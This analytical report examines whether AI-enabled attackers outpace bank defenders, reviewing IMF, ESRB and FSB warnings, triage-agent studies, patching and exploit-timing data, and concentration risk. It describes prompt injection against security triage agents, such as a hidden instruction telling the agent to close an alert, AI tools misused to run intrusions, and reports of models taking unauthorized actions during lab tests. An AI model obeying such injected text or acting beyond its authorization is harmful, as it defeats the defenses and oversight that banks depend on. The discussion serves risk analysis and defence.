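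About 83 percent of the gain came from how the agent arranged the work, closing emails it judged harmless so that analysts never had to open them. The saving depends on trusting those judgments. In the calculation with the less accurate agent, the process caught 70 percent of malicious emails on average, compared with 79 percent for analysts working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish whether protection fell.

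Studies of working security centers also found large time savings, but used weaker methods. Saju and Azim report that their system cut average triage time from hours to under 10 minutes. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the most frequent users of their agent saved 30 to 50 percent of the time per ticket, but the estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand. The study covered only six analysts and 108 tickets, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. They used its text in 91 percent of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67 percent. They became much more willing to use the agent once it attached screenshots of its sources, because they could check its claims without repeating the searches.

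There is less evidence about containment and recovery than about triage. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), an AI assistant cut investigation time from three hours to one and the share of false positives from 70 to 35 percent during an exercise with simulated attacks on port systems. *Diviner* (2026) covers several thousand faults in large-scale computing infrastructure. Teams that used its AI agent took about 52 percent less time to bring a problem under control after detecting it. But the agent was not assigned at random, and attackers, unlike ordinary faults, may try to hide or come back.

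This evidence supports the IMF's view that AI can shorten response times, most strongly for triage, but none of it measures how quickly a bank contains an intrusion or how much time a typical bank has saved. The bank-specific evidence on fraud is also limited, since Project Hertha used artificial data and the $1.5 million transfer that Mythos helped to stop was a single case.

### Should AI act without asking?

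A bank could save more time by letting AI isolate machines or block payments without approval. If the breakout time is 27 seconds, an analyst would barely have time to read the alert. A payment can also leave the bank within seconds, and the bank may never recover the money.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Bono's experiment, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 percent of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17 percent for analysts working without it. Both groups misjudged about half of the harmless emails that the agent had wrongly called malicious. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show another drawback of human review. When people check every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6 to 0.7 percent, but the detection rate also falls, from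 97.1 to 88.5 percent. The model assumes that reviewers recognize 90 percent of real attacks, so they dismiss some that the machine had caught.

The main argument against automatic action is that mistakes cause outages. At the imaginary bank, even the good triage system would wrongly pass on about 120 alerts a day. An analyst can close each one in a few minutes, but a system that acted on them would lock out that many legitimate employees, customers or machines. In the port exercise, analysts had to reverse blocks that the AI had not been meant to make. A wrong decision about a payment server could cause the disruption an attacker wanted. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's settlement system and a February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services as disruptions that spilled into core markets. A mistake at one bank would usually do less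 damage, but a large bank handles payments for many others.

Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 criminals fed malicious instructions to legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organizations, making them produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. A triage agent is exposed to this because it reads text that outsiders can write, such as the subject line of an email or the name typed into a login form. An attacker could hide an instruction there telling the agent to close the alert. If the agent can isolate machines, an attacker could also stage suspicious activity to trick the bank into shutting down its own systems. Banstola and colleagues limited this danger by letting their agent read data but not change anything, so the worst result of a bad run was a wasted or misleading investigation.

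The IMF Note calls for "machine-speed defense" with strong human oversight, but does not specify which actions AI should take alone. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions, which would allow a bank to decide which actions need approval based on how much harm a mistake would do. The bank could let AI disconnect a single laptop at night or hold a payment to a new recipient for an hour, because staff can quickly undo either action. Disconnecting a payment server would still need a person's approval, even though the delay might give an intruder time to reach other systems.

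## Are attackers ahead of defenders?

The IMF argued in May 2026 that attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit a vulnerability faster than firms can patch it. For any one flaw, a bank is exposed from the day a working exploit first exists until the day it installs the patch. If the bank installs the patch first, it has no exposed days.

| A working exploit exists on | The bank installs the patch on | Exposed days |
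|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Day 30 | 0 |
| Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| Day 2 | Day 15 | 13 |

The bank in the second row patches as fast as the one in the first, but it has 28 exposed days because the attacker got faster. Patching twice as fast would still leave it with 13. With a zero-day, attackers may have the exploit before the flaw is disclosed. If they had it ten days before disclosure, a bank that patches on day 30 has 40 exposed days.

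Each day that a bank's machine is vulnerable gives attackers an opportunity, but many such days pass without a break-in. An attacker still has to choose that bank, reach the machine and get past its other defenses.

### Why patching takes weeks

Banks are slow to patch partly because a bad patch can stop payments. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, describes the obstacles in its July 2026 report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*. Regulation requires banks to follow a structured process for changing their systems, in which they assess the risk, test the patch and validate the result while keeping services running. Banks also depend on vendors that may be slow to produce patches, and on open-source projects that can't keep up with reported flaws. Some old systems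 are hard to secure because they weren't designed with security in mind.

Skipping the tests would be risky. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update took down computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

According to Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, most enterprises need about five months to close half of the vulnerabilities they have open today. If that rate held, a firm with 1,000 open vulnerabilities would still have 250 of them after ten months. The figure covers enterprises in general, and banks may be faster or slower.

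A patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed and work out the flaw. The ESRB reports that AI models can already do this consistently and quickly, and that the most capable ones can reportedly go from flaw to working exploit in well under a day. A bank that spends 30 days testing a patch would then be exposed for about 29 days. In the extreme case, which the ESRB calls an "unpatchable" window, attackers would turn the patch into an exploit before anyone could test and install it.

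### How fast is time to exploit falling?

The IMF's main evidence that attackers are speeding up is a chart in the June Note. For each year since 2018, Adrian and colleagues plotted the average time to exploit against the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure (zero-days). The average time falls from hundreds of days to almost none, while the zero-day share rises. The data come from the website Zero Day Clock. Its methods page, *The Signatories*, gives the zero-day share as 37 percent across all years and 68 percent for 2026.

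In October, Vamvakidis and Wu went further, writing that in more than 70 percent of the cases reported so far in 2026, software providers had "almost no time to patch vulnerabilities" before attackers exploited them. They put the 2021 share at less than half that, and wrote that a provider then usually had nearly 300 days to write a patch. They named no source for these numbers. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* gives a median of 84 days for 2021. Perhaps the IMF used an average, which a few very slow cases can pull far above the median.

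If the IMF did rely on the Zero Day Clock, its October wording goes beyond the data. The site measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US government's vulnerability database to its first confirmed use in an attack, and doesn't take patch dates into account. For example, a software maker that learned of a flaw in January and released a patch on the day the flaw was published in April had three months to write the patch, even if attacks began that same day. The Note has a similar slip, because its text refers to the time since "discovery" of a vulnerability but its chart measures from public disclosure.

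The publication dates are a problem too. In March, Jericho (2026) criticized the project in *Zero Day Clock*, pointing out that the CVE list, the public catalog in which most known flaws get a number, does not record when a flaw became public. Suppose a maker announces and patches a flaw on 1 March, attacks begin on 5 March and the CVE entry appears on 10 March. The Zero Day Clock would count a zero-day, although banks had a patch four days before the first attack. For 2024 the site counted 320 zero-days, while VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on, counted 89. Jericho therefore has a reason to find fault with free data, but the objection about dates is sound.

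Classification errors can greatly change counts of flaws exploited before disclosure. In November, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) reported in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* on 3,758 exploited flaws recorded by the vulnerability-tracking software they develop at Luxembourg's computer incident response center. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and further corrections reduced it to 69.

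Two biases in the Zero Day Clock make the fall in time to exploit look steeper. The first inflates the figures for the early years. The US government's catalog of exploited flaws opened in November 2021 with 287 entries. If attackers used a flaw in 2018 but the first dated record is its listing in the catalog, its time to exploit can appear to be more than three years. The site fills some of these gaps with the publication dates of exploit code, but an exploit's publication and its first use in an attack are different events.

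The second bias affects the latest years, because slow exploitations have not happened yet. Suppose attackers always behave the same way, and of every 100 flaws they will ever exploit, they use 40 on the day of disclosure and the other 60 exactly a year later. Someone looking back after three years finds a zero-day share of 40 percent and a median time to exploit of 365 days. After six months, only the first 40 are visible, so the zero-day share is 100 percent and the median is zero. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and the Zero Day Clock acknowledges that it pulls the figures for 2025 and 2026 down. *Certifying Ghosts*, a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, takes its 2025 median of zero from the same data, so that figure needs the same caution.

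One way around the problem is to give every flaw the same amount of time to be exploited. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits, counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with his figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). By this measure, early exploitation has barely grown.

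Garrity also looked at all 495 flaws, of any age, that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in that half-year. For 23.43 percent of them, the first evidence of exploitation came on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93 percent in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Garrity is not habitually skeptical of claims that attackers are getting faster, since he signed the Zero Day Clock's call to action, and most of the site's dates come from VulnCheck's own catalog.

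The 68 percent and 23 percent figures come from much the same data but count different flaws. The Zero Day Clock's figure for 2026 covers only flaws with a 2026 CVE number, so it leaves out older flaws that attackers began exploiting this year. Garrity's figure includes them. His 23.43 percent comes to about 116 flaws. If all of those are among the roughly 200 that attackers exploited within a month of publication, they make up 58 percent of that group. The higher figures are more useful to a bank deciding how quickly it must react to new flaws, but its overall patching plan also needs to cover the many old flaws that attackers still exploit.

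Few records show whether a patch was available before attackers exploited a flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for only 590 of their 3,758 exploited flaws, and 455 remained after they removed cases with unreliable exploitation dates. The patch came first in 307 of these, exploitation came first in 59, and the order was unclear in 89. When exploitation came first, the patch followed a median of 7.6 days later. Most of the exploitation dates are when a catalog listed the flaw, often well after the first attack, so the true share of flaws exploited before a patch existed could be considerably higher.

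Attackers have probably become faster, as the IMF says, but the chart exaggerates by how much.

### Most flaws are never used

The zero-day shares above cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a minority of recorded flaws. In the first half of 2026, Garrity found 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because the number of published flaws grew 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones grew 10 percent.

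The 1.4 percent and the IMF's 70 percent can both be right because the first is a share of all recorded flaws and the second is a share of exploited flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of every 1,000 recorded flaws, and 70 percent of those without warning, banks get no warning of about 10 flaws. At Garrity's 23 percent, they get no warning of about three. The other 986 may never matter, but nobody can tell in advance exactly which ones they are.

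Even the 1.4 percent doesn't measure the chance that a new flaw will be exploited, because it includes old flaws in the exploited count but divides by only the flaws published in those six months. Tracking the flaws published in a single year gives a clearer estimate. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 1 percent of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). Some of the rest will be exploited later.

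Low exploitation rates let defenders compete by focusing on the few flaws that attackers use. No bank could install 1,000 patches in three days, but it might manage 14. Garrity notes that updated US government guidance recommends patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or when an attack could be automated or do great damage. If an exploit appeared on day 2, patching on day 3 would leave a bank exposed for one day. But if banks wait for evidence of exploitation, someone has to be attacked before they patch.

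Attackers have not been unusually likely to exploit flaws found with the help of AI. Of 1,061 such flaws that Garrity traced, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. But defenders found and reported most of these flaws, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to register it.

### Thousands of reports, few fixes

A bank can't install a patch until someone has written it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and Garrity checked on 2 November how many had been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 217 flaws were listed as fixed, 4,866 had gone to the projects' maintainers but were still waiting, and 193 had not yet reached the maintainers. About 4 percent of the valid flaws in the ledger had therefore been fixed.

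Poireault's article also says that less than 0.5 percent of Anthropic's 37,966 findings were fixed. (The correct figure is 0.57 percent.) This percentage is a poor measure of repair because it includes flaws that maintainers don't know about and so can't fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

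The trend is more worrying than the total. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some fixes are probably missing from the ledger, since Garrity found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes listed. Anthropic later counted 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even on that count, about seven in eight flaws had no confirmed patch.

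The ledger also leaves out a lot of successful work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that owns the code and pays the programmers can fix flaws much faster than a volunteer who receives a stranger's report.

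Some of the reports waste the volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings are real. Results from one project aren't enough to refute that figure, but they show how much checking maintainers may have to do themselves.

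From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait only 30 days before publishing the details of serious flaws. Others often wait as long as 90 days. A shorter deadline pushes software makers to fix flaws faster, but if they miss it, attackers can read about a flaw before a patch exists.

### What AI can do in a simulated attack

Statistics on past attacks are of little use for judging what the newest models make possible. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this directly with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Adrian and colleagues report that in April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level tasks.

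A harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Its researchers count how many steps each model completes as it processes more text, which shows how much further it gets with more spending. According to the ESRB, models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of the steps on average, or about 11. Mythos was the first to finish all 32 without help. In the institute's May update, which the ESRB used, the latest models completed the whole attack on a budget that had not been enough for earlier ones.

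A long attack becomes feasible quite suddenly as models improve, because errors accumulate over the steps. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 95 percent of the time, it would complete all 32 steps in about 19 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 72 percent. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because a single control that stops half of all attackers at one step halves the success rate of the entire attack.

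The test is good evidence that a model can carry out a long intrusion by itself, but weaker evidence that it could do so at a bank, where analysts may notice an intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine.

### Attacks that have happened

Criminals and spies use AI. CrowdStrike found that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. Adrian and colleagues cite this figure but give no separate number for finance or for attacks in which AI found the flaw.

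In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organizations, including financial institutions. The AI carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and the group broke into a small number of the organizations. Anthropic did not name the victims. The attacks happened months before Mythos and used a tool that anyone could buy.

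The ESRB wrote in July that data on how people were using the most capable models in practice were limited. Its report describes invented scenarios in which AI-powered attacks bankrupt crypto firms and put a bank into resolution. Real attacks may also go unrecognized as AI-powered, because a bank's logs can show which commands an intruder ran but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them.

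### The case for the defenders

Defenders have some advantages that speed statistics don't measure. A bank or its supplier has the source code of its own programs and can run them in a test environment as often as it likes, while an outsider may see only a login page. Defenders can also scan for flaws first if developers give them early access to a new model. Removing a flaw blocks every attacker who might have used it, and an exploit loses most of its value once its targets have installed the patch.

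Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 80 of them. The maker runs the model and fixes all 80. An attacker whose model finds the same flaws now finds nothing, and one whose model finds a random 80 percent finds only 16 of the remaining 20. Either way, scanning first leaves the attacker far fewer flaws to find. But if the maker has fixed only 10 of the 80, an attacker with the same model finds the other 70.

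Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which Garrity attributes to others finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Such overlap makes delaying repairs more dangerous.

The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier technologies. It doesn't say when this will happen. Garrity is more optimistic and thinks that giving defenders advanced models is already more likely to help them than to help attackers. The evidence fits an answer that varies by type of software. Owners who can repair their own code quickly may already be improving their position against attackers, but known flaws are accumulating in systems that depend on volunteers, slow vendors or rare maintenance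 windows.

### Have the two buffers held?

The IMF expected two protections to erode quickly: restricted access to the most capable models, and the difficulty of attacking specialized financial software.

In December, Anthropic still controlled who could use its strongest cyber models, but its October program was far broader than the original Glasswing group, and OpenAI already had similar models. More developers are likely to follow, because Mythos's cyber skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every developer is pursuing, and not from specific training to attack systems. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

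Attackers can also work around the restrictions. They don't need the best model to turn a published patch into an exploit, and they may be able to steal access to better ones. VulnCheck watched intruders break into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and collect passwords that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. The restrictions can hurt defenders too. During the US export ban, European institutions that had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models lost it.

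IMF staff soon qualified the second buffer. In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues wrote that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in old or specialized code, including in languages that few human attackers know. In the same Note, they still counted AI's more limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor. These statements can both be true, because a model that can read COBOL is little use to an attacker who doesn't have the bank's code. A leak or a stolen copy would remove that protection.

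The larger weakness of this buffer is that attackers can go around it. A third of the flaws that Garrity recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites. Attackers also kept targeting firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks, from makers such as Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks. They were especially quick to exploit security tools and programs for managing employees' devices. Banks use all these kinds of products. An intruder who gets in through an unpatched firewall and finds an administrator's password can reach the core banking system without exploiting any flaw in it.

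## When does an attacker's lead become a threat to financial stability?

An intruder who gets through an unpatched firewall and reaches a core banking system has compromised one bank. The IMF's warning concerns the whole financial system, and several more things have to go wrong before a breach at one bank threatens it. The May post mentions all of them but doesn't set them out in order, and the June Note explains how some of them work.

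| Step | In the May post | Added in the June Note |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit flaws faster than firms patch them | The authors say this is already so | AI reduces the expertise, time and coordination an attack needs |
| The flaw is in something many institutions share | Common software and shared providers | Relying on one provider is a separate risk from using the same technology |
| Attackers hit several institutions at once | The effects below could follow "if multiple institutions are affected simultaneously" | Old systems, tight links between firms and poor knowledge of what depends on what help a disruption spread |
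| Confidence, payments, funding or asset prices suffer | All four could happen | Long outages could also strain banks' capital, and fraud could damage trust |
| The system cannot absorb the damage | The authors leave this as the question for authorities | Markets and lenders may react faster than authorities are used to |

The chain of events from an attacker's lead to a financial crisis can break at any step, so the IMF post could describe attackers as ahead without predicting a crisis. Banks may install the patch in time, the flaw may be in a program that only a few banks use, or the first attack may alert the others. Banks that are hit may restore their systems within hours. If they don't, the central bank may lend to them until they do.

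### Why beating one bank is rarely enough

Suppose criminals encrypt a mid-sized bank's files and shut it down for three days. Its customers miss payments, and afterward some of them move their deposits. But the deposits go to other banks, so the money is still in the banking system, and those banks can lend some of it back to the attacked bank. If they won't, the central bank can lend against the attacked bank's loans, which are as sound as they were before the attack.

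According to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), isolated incidents are unlikely to matter much for financial stability. A systemic episode would require both "simultaneous, severe and prolonged" attacks on several banks, or on providers that many of them use, and a loss of confidence in a large enough part of the system. The IMF's May wording covers only simultaneity. Severity and duration are useful additions, because a hundred banks that go down for ten minutes may do less harm than five that go down for a week.

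An attack on one institution can still threaten financial stability if others can't operate without it. Vamvakidis and Wu wrote in October that disruption could spread from a major incident at a single large institution, payment system, cloud provider or software platform. An OECD analysis of cyber threats to finance explains this by comparison with manufacturing, where trouble at the only company that makes a very specific part stops production at the factories that need it. The risk therefore depends on how easily customers can replace a firm, as well as on its size.

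Attackers could also weaken the system slowly, without hitting many banks at once. Banco de España points out that severe, repeated incidents would force banks to spend more on security, raise funding costs for banks that look unsafe, and cause losses on loans to companies harmed by attacks. Lower profits would leave banks with less capital for the next recession. The May post does not discuss this possibility, which would be hard to notice because the damage would build up without an obvious crisis.

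### What banks share

Banks that use the same operating system or open-source component each run their own copy on separate machines. An attacker with an exploit for that software still has to break into each bank separately, and a bank that patches early is safe from that exploit even if others are not.

Many banks run their systems on shared cloud providers, which Adrian and colleagues call potential single points of failure. An attacker who disables one provider's machines can disrupt all the banks that use them with a single attack. Those banks have to wait for the provider to repair the fault, but it can do so for all of them at once.

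Relying on the same AI provider can expose many banks at once. If most banks use the same model to triage security alerts, a hidden instruction that manipulates it at one bank may well work at the others. An outage at the model's developer would leave them all without the tool on the same day, possibly during an attack. Banks can also lose access without an attack, as European institutions did during the US export ban.

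Finance also shares infrastructure with other industries. A bank with flawless software still needs electricity and a working network connection, and its backup generators can run for only a limited time. Shocks can also spread from finance to those industries, because power and telephone companies can't collect from customers or pay suppliers if payments stop.

Banks don't always know where their dependencies overlap. Suppose a bank pays two companies to process its card payments, so that one can take over if the other fails. If both companies rent space in the same cloud data center, they may fail together. Adrian and colleagues report that authorities are only beginning to monitor such dependencies and have few standard measures for them. The OECD reports that attackers have been shifting toward indirect routes through smaller suppliers. The most dangerous shared supplier may therefore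 be one that supervisors haven't identified.

### Twenty banks

To illustrate the effect of sharing, suppose 20 banks each have a 2 percent chance of an outage in any given week. Together, they would average 0.4 outages a week, or about 21 a year.

If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same week is the sum, for k from 5 to 20, of

C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20 − k),

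where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. The sum is about 0.0000386, which means once in 26,000 weeks, or 500 years.

Now suppose one shared component causes every outage. Each bank still has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given week, and the average is still 0.4 failures per week. But all 20 banks fail together, about once in 50 weeks. A supervisor who looked only at how often each bank failed would see no difference.

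Real banks fall between these cases, and even a little sharing changes the result. If the shared component accounts for 0.1 of the 2 percentage points, all 20 banks fail together about once every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years.

An attacker's lead instead raises the risk at each bank. If it doubles that risk to 4 percent, five or more banks would have outages in the same week about once in 20 years, roughly 25 times as often as before, even if the outages are independent. If one shared component caused every outage, all 20 banks would go down together every 25 weeks on average. A lead is therefore dangerous even if banks share nothing, but sharing a lot makes it much more dangerous.

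Sharing a provider can also make each bank safer but the system more fragile. Suppose the 20 banks all move to a provider so well defended that the weekly risk falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Each bank was right to move, because it now has three-quarters fewer outages. But all 20 now fail together about once in four years, when previously even five failing together was a once-in-500-years event. No bank has much reason to take this into account, since most of the harm falls on others. Adrian and colleagues argue more generally that firms' incentives to deal with cyber risk may differ from what is best for society, and conclude that public intervention is necessary.

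Joint failures do more damage than the same number of separate ones because they use up reserves. Another bank might receive 5 from each of the 20 banks every day, pay out 100 and keep 30 in spare cash. If one of the 20 is down, this bank can cover the missing 5 many times a year, because it gets the money later each time. But if seven are down at once, it is missing 35 and can't make all its payments, so banks that nobody attacked also start to run short.

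### Why the IMF worries about scale

Adrian and colleagues think the main danger comes from the speed, frequency and breadth of attacks, much more than from new techniques. Suppose a working exploit for a program shared by 20 banks exists on day 2, and all the banks install the patch on day 30. A skilled team that needs two weeks to break into a bank, and can attack only one at a time, gets into two before the patch stops it. If the same team has AI agents that can work on all 20 banks in parallel, it may use the same flaw and method to get into every bank in those four weeks, which could cause a crisis rather than two separate incidents.

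This also explains why much of the official advice is ordinary. In its spring risk report, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, recommended multifactor authentication and timely patching against AI-enabled attacks, according to PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026). Adrian and colleagues also expect many existing protections to remain relevant if firms strengthen them and use them more widely, but they don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul in the medium term.

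Fraud is a partial exception. The Note describes AI's effect on it as "a qualitative escalation", because anyone can now produce convincing fake voices, videos and news in large amounts. Suppose an outage has already frightened a bank's customers, and then a fake recording appears of the chief executive saying their money is gone. Faster patching would not stop the recording, which could cause a cyber run, a rapid withdrawal of deposits or other funding because of a cyber incident.

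The IMF's chain also leaves out attackers' motives. An extortionist might want to hit many banks through one provider, and a government at war might want to stop the payment system, but a thief needs that system working to move the money. The OECD cites evidence that cyber incidents have risen and fallen with geopolitical risk in some periods, so the chance of a mass attack probably depends on politics as well as AI.

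Some disruptions happen without a malicious attacker. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models took unauthorized action against outside systems. Defenders can also cause outages at many banks at once. On 22 October, Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, reported that security agencies were urging organizations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. If many banks respond by disconnecting the same system, their customers lose the service just as they would in a successful attack.

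### What would count as outpacing?

Neither the IMF post nor the Note defines "outpace" or gives a way to measure the attackers' lead, a threshold, or a probability.

The chain of events from an attacker's lead to a financial crisis suggests that the threat is a matter of degree, although the IMF's word "when" suggests a threshold. Suppose attackers exploit four serious flaws in shared technology each year before most banks have patched them. One in ten of these attacks stops many banks in the same week, and one in 20 of those outages lasts longer than the system's spare cash and emergency lending can cover. A crisis would then happen about once in 50 years. If attackers doubled their pace and nothing else changed, it would happen once in 25 years. If authorities then halved the share of mass outages that turn into crises, it would again happen once in 50 years. The IMF doesn't estimate any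 of these numbers, so a finance minister can't work out from its warning how much protection to buy.

The Note's proposals for surveillance could help authorities judge when an attacker's lead threatens financial stability. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to include cyber risk in the dashboards they use to track dangers to the financial system. Their examples are indicators of how concentrated critical digital services are and whether AI has become capable enough to leave defenders much less time to respond. They don't specify how to calculate either indicator.

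Authorities could measure pace by recording, for each serious flaw in widely used software, when a working exploit first existed and when banks handling, say, 90 percent of payments had installed the patch. If the gap between those dates kept growing, attackers would be outpacing defenders in the way that matters for financial stability. The IMF's chart of time to exploit can't show this because it has no data on when banks patched.

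Tests of AI models are harder to use as a warning signal. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100 percent on Cybench, a standard test of hacking skill, so it can no longer measure whether a newer model is better. Adrian and colleagues warn that supervisors who rely too heavily on such scores, or on developers' own certifications, may underestimate what the models can do.

A simple measure of concentration is the chance that two banks picked at random use the same provider. If ten of the 20 banks use one company, six use another and four use a third, the chance is about 35 percent. If five companies each serve four banks, it is about 16 percent. But this measure doesn't reflect whether all the companies share a supplier, or whether replacing a provider would take a day or a year. The Note therefore asks authorities to assess how replaceable each provider is.

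Asset prices need a separate measure. In July, Adrian called for better information on trading strategies that move together. If many funds use AI models that sell on the same signal, a reported cyberattack could push prices down before people have time to confirm the news.

Incident reports could show whether an attack is hitting several firms. The Note recommends that firms promptly report, in a consistent format, which functions have failed, what those functions depend on and how long recovery should take. If five banks named the same component within an hour, the authority would see a pattern that no bank could see alone.

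To test how much damage the financial system can absorb, the Note proposes exercises that combine an outage with its financial consequences, including cash shortages, forced sales and demands for margin (the collateral that traders must provide to cover possible losses). Such an exercise could provide the missing threshold. If it showed, for example, that banks could withstand a payment outage of two days but not three, authorities could say that attackers are dangerously ahead when they can disable a shared service for more than two days.

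### Later judgments

When Kristalina Georgieva told CBS in April that the system was not ready, she was judging whether it could absorb an attack. Her June remark about destroying the financial system was about what an attacker might achieve. That remark goes further than anything in the May post or the Note, and it leaves out the steps between an attack and that outcome.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in late August. Seers, writing for Reuters, and Martin both reported that he called AI's impact on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. But in the FSB's press release (2026), the phrase directly follows a sentence about frontier AI models,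 so it most naturally has a narrower meaning, the most immediate concern about those models. The order of topics in the release doesn't show whether Bailey considered AI more urgent than a disorderly fall in markets, because the summary lists AI first but the main text covers the market risk first.

Bailey's reasoning closely resembles the IMF's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms rely on a few outside providers. He also asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

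Bailey's letter carries the authority of a second international body, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the IMF is a member of the FSB. The FSB also sought information from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had caused the alarm. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed in May to brief the FSB, at Bailey's request, on weaknesses that Mythos had found.

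Bailey raised a risk that the IMF's May post does not mention. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) describes his concern that AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, which could spread shocks between markets. Banks depend on some of the same companies for computing and defensive AI, so a serious attack on one of them could interrupt banking services and reduce the value of banks' investments at the same time. The FSB (2026) had reported in June that its members were particularly worried about a combination of shocks triggering several weaknesses at once.

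The IMF's October stability report identified three main risks: cyberattacks, a fall in AI-related asset prices and a sharp rise in government bond yields. According to the report, each would threaten financial stability only if existing weaknesses amplified it. Financial authorities also call these weaknesses "vulnerabilities", but they mean problems such as heavy borrowing, not software flaws. According to 耿 and 刘, the harm would come through damage to key financial functions and the supply of credit.

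Vamvakidis and Wu reported that global banks as a group remained resilient in the IMF's adverse stress scenario, but banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. They also reported that pension funds and insurers had bought more assets that are hard to sell quickly, and that governments had less room to support their economies after a shock. They did not say that the scenario included a cyberattack, but the figures suggest that an attack in late 2026 would have hit a financial system somewhat less able to absorb losses than a year before.

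The October condition fits some kinds of damage better than others. Existing weaknesses matter a great deal in a fire sale, which is much worse when investors have borrowed heavily. But a long payment outage would stop people buying food and companies paying wages even if every bank had plenty of capital. Since financial stability includes the ability to keep making payments, an attack that stopped them for long enough would threaten it whether or not markets were already weak.

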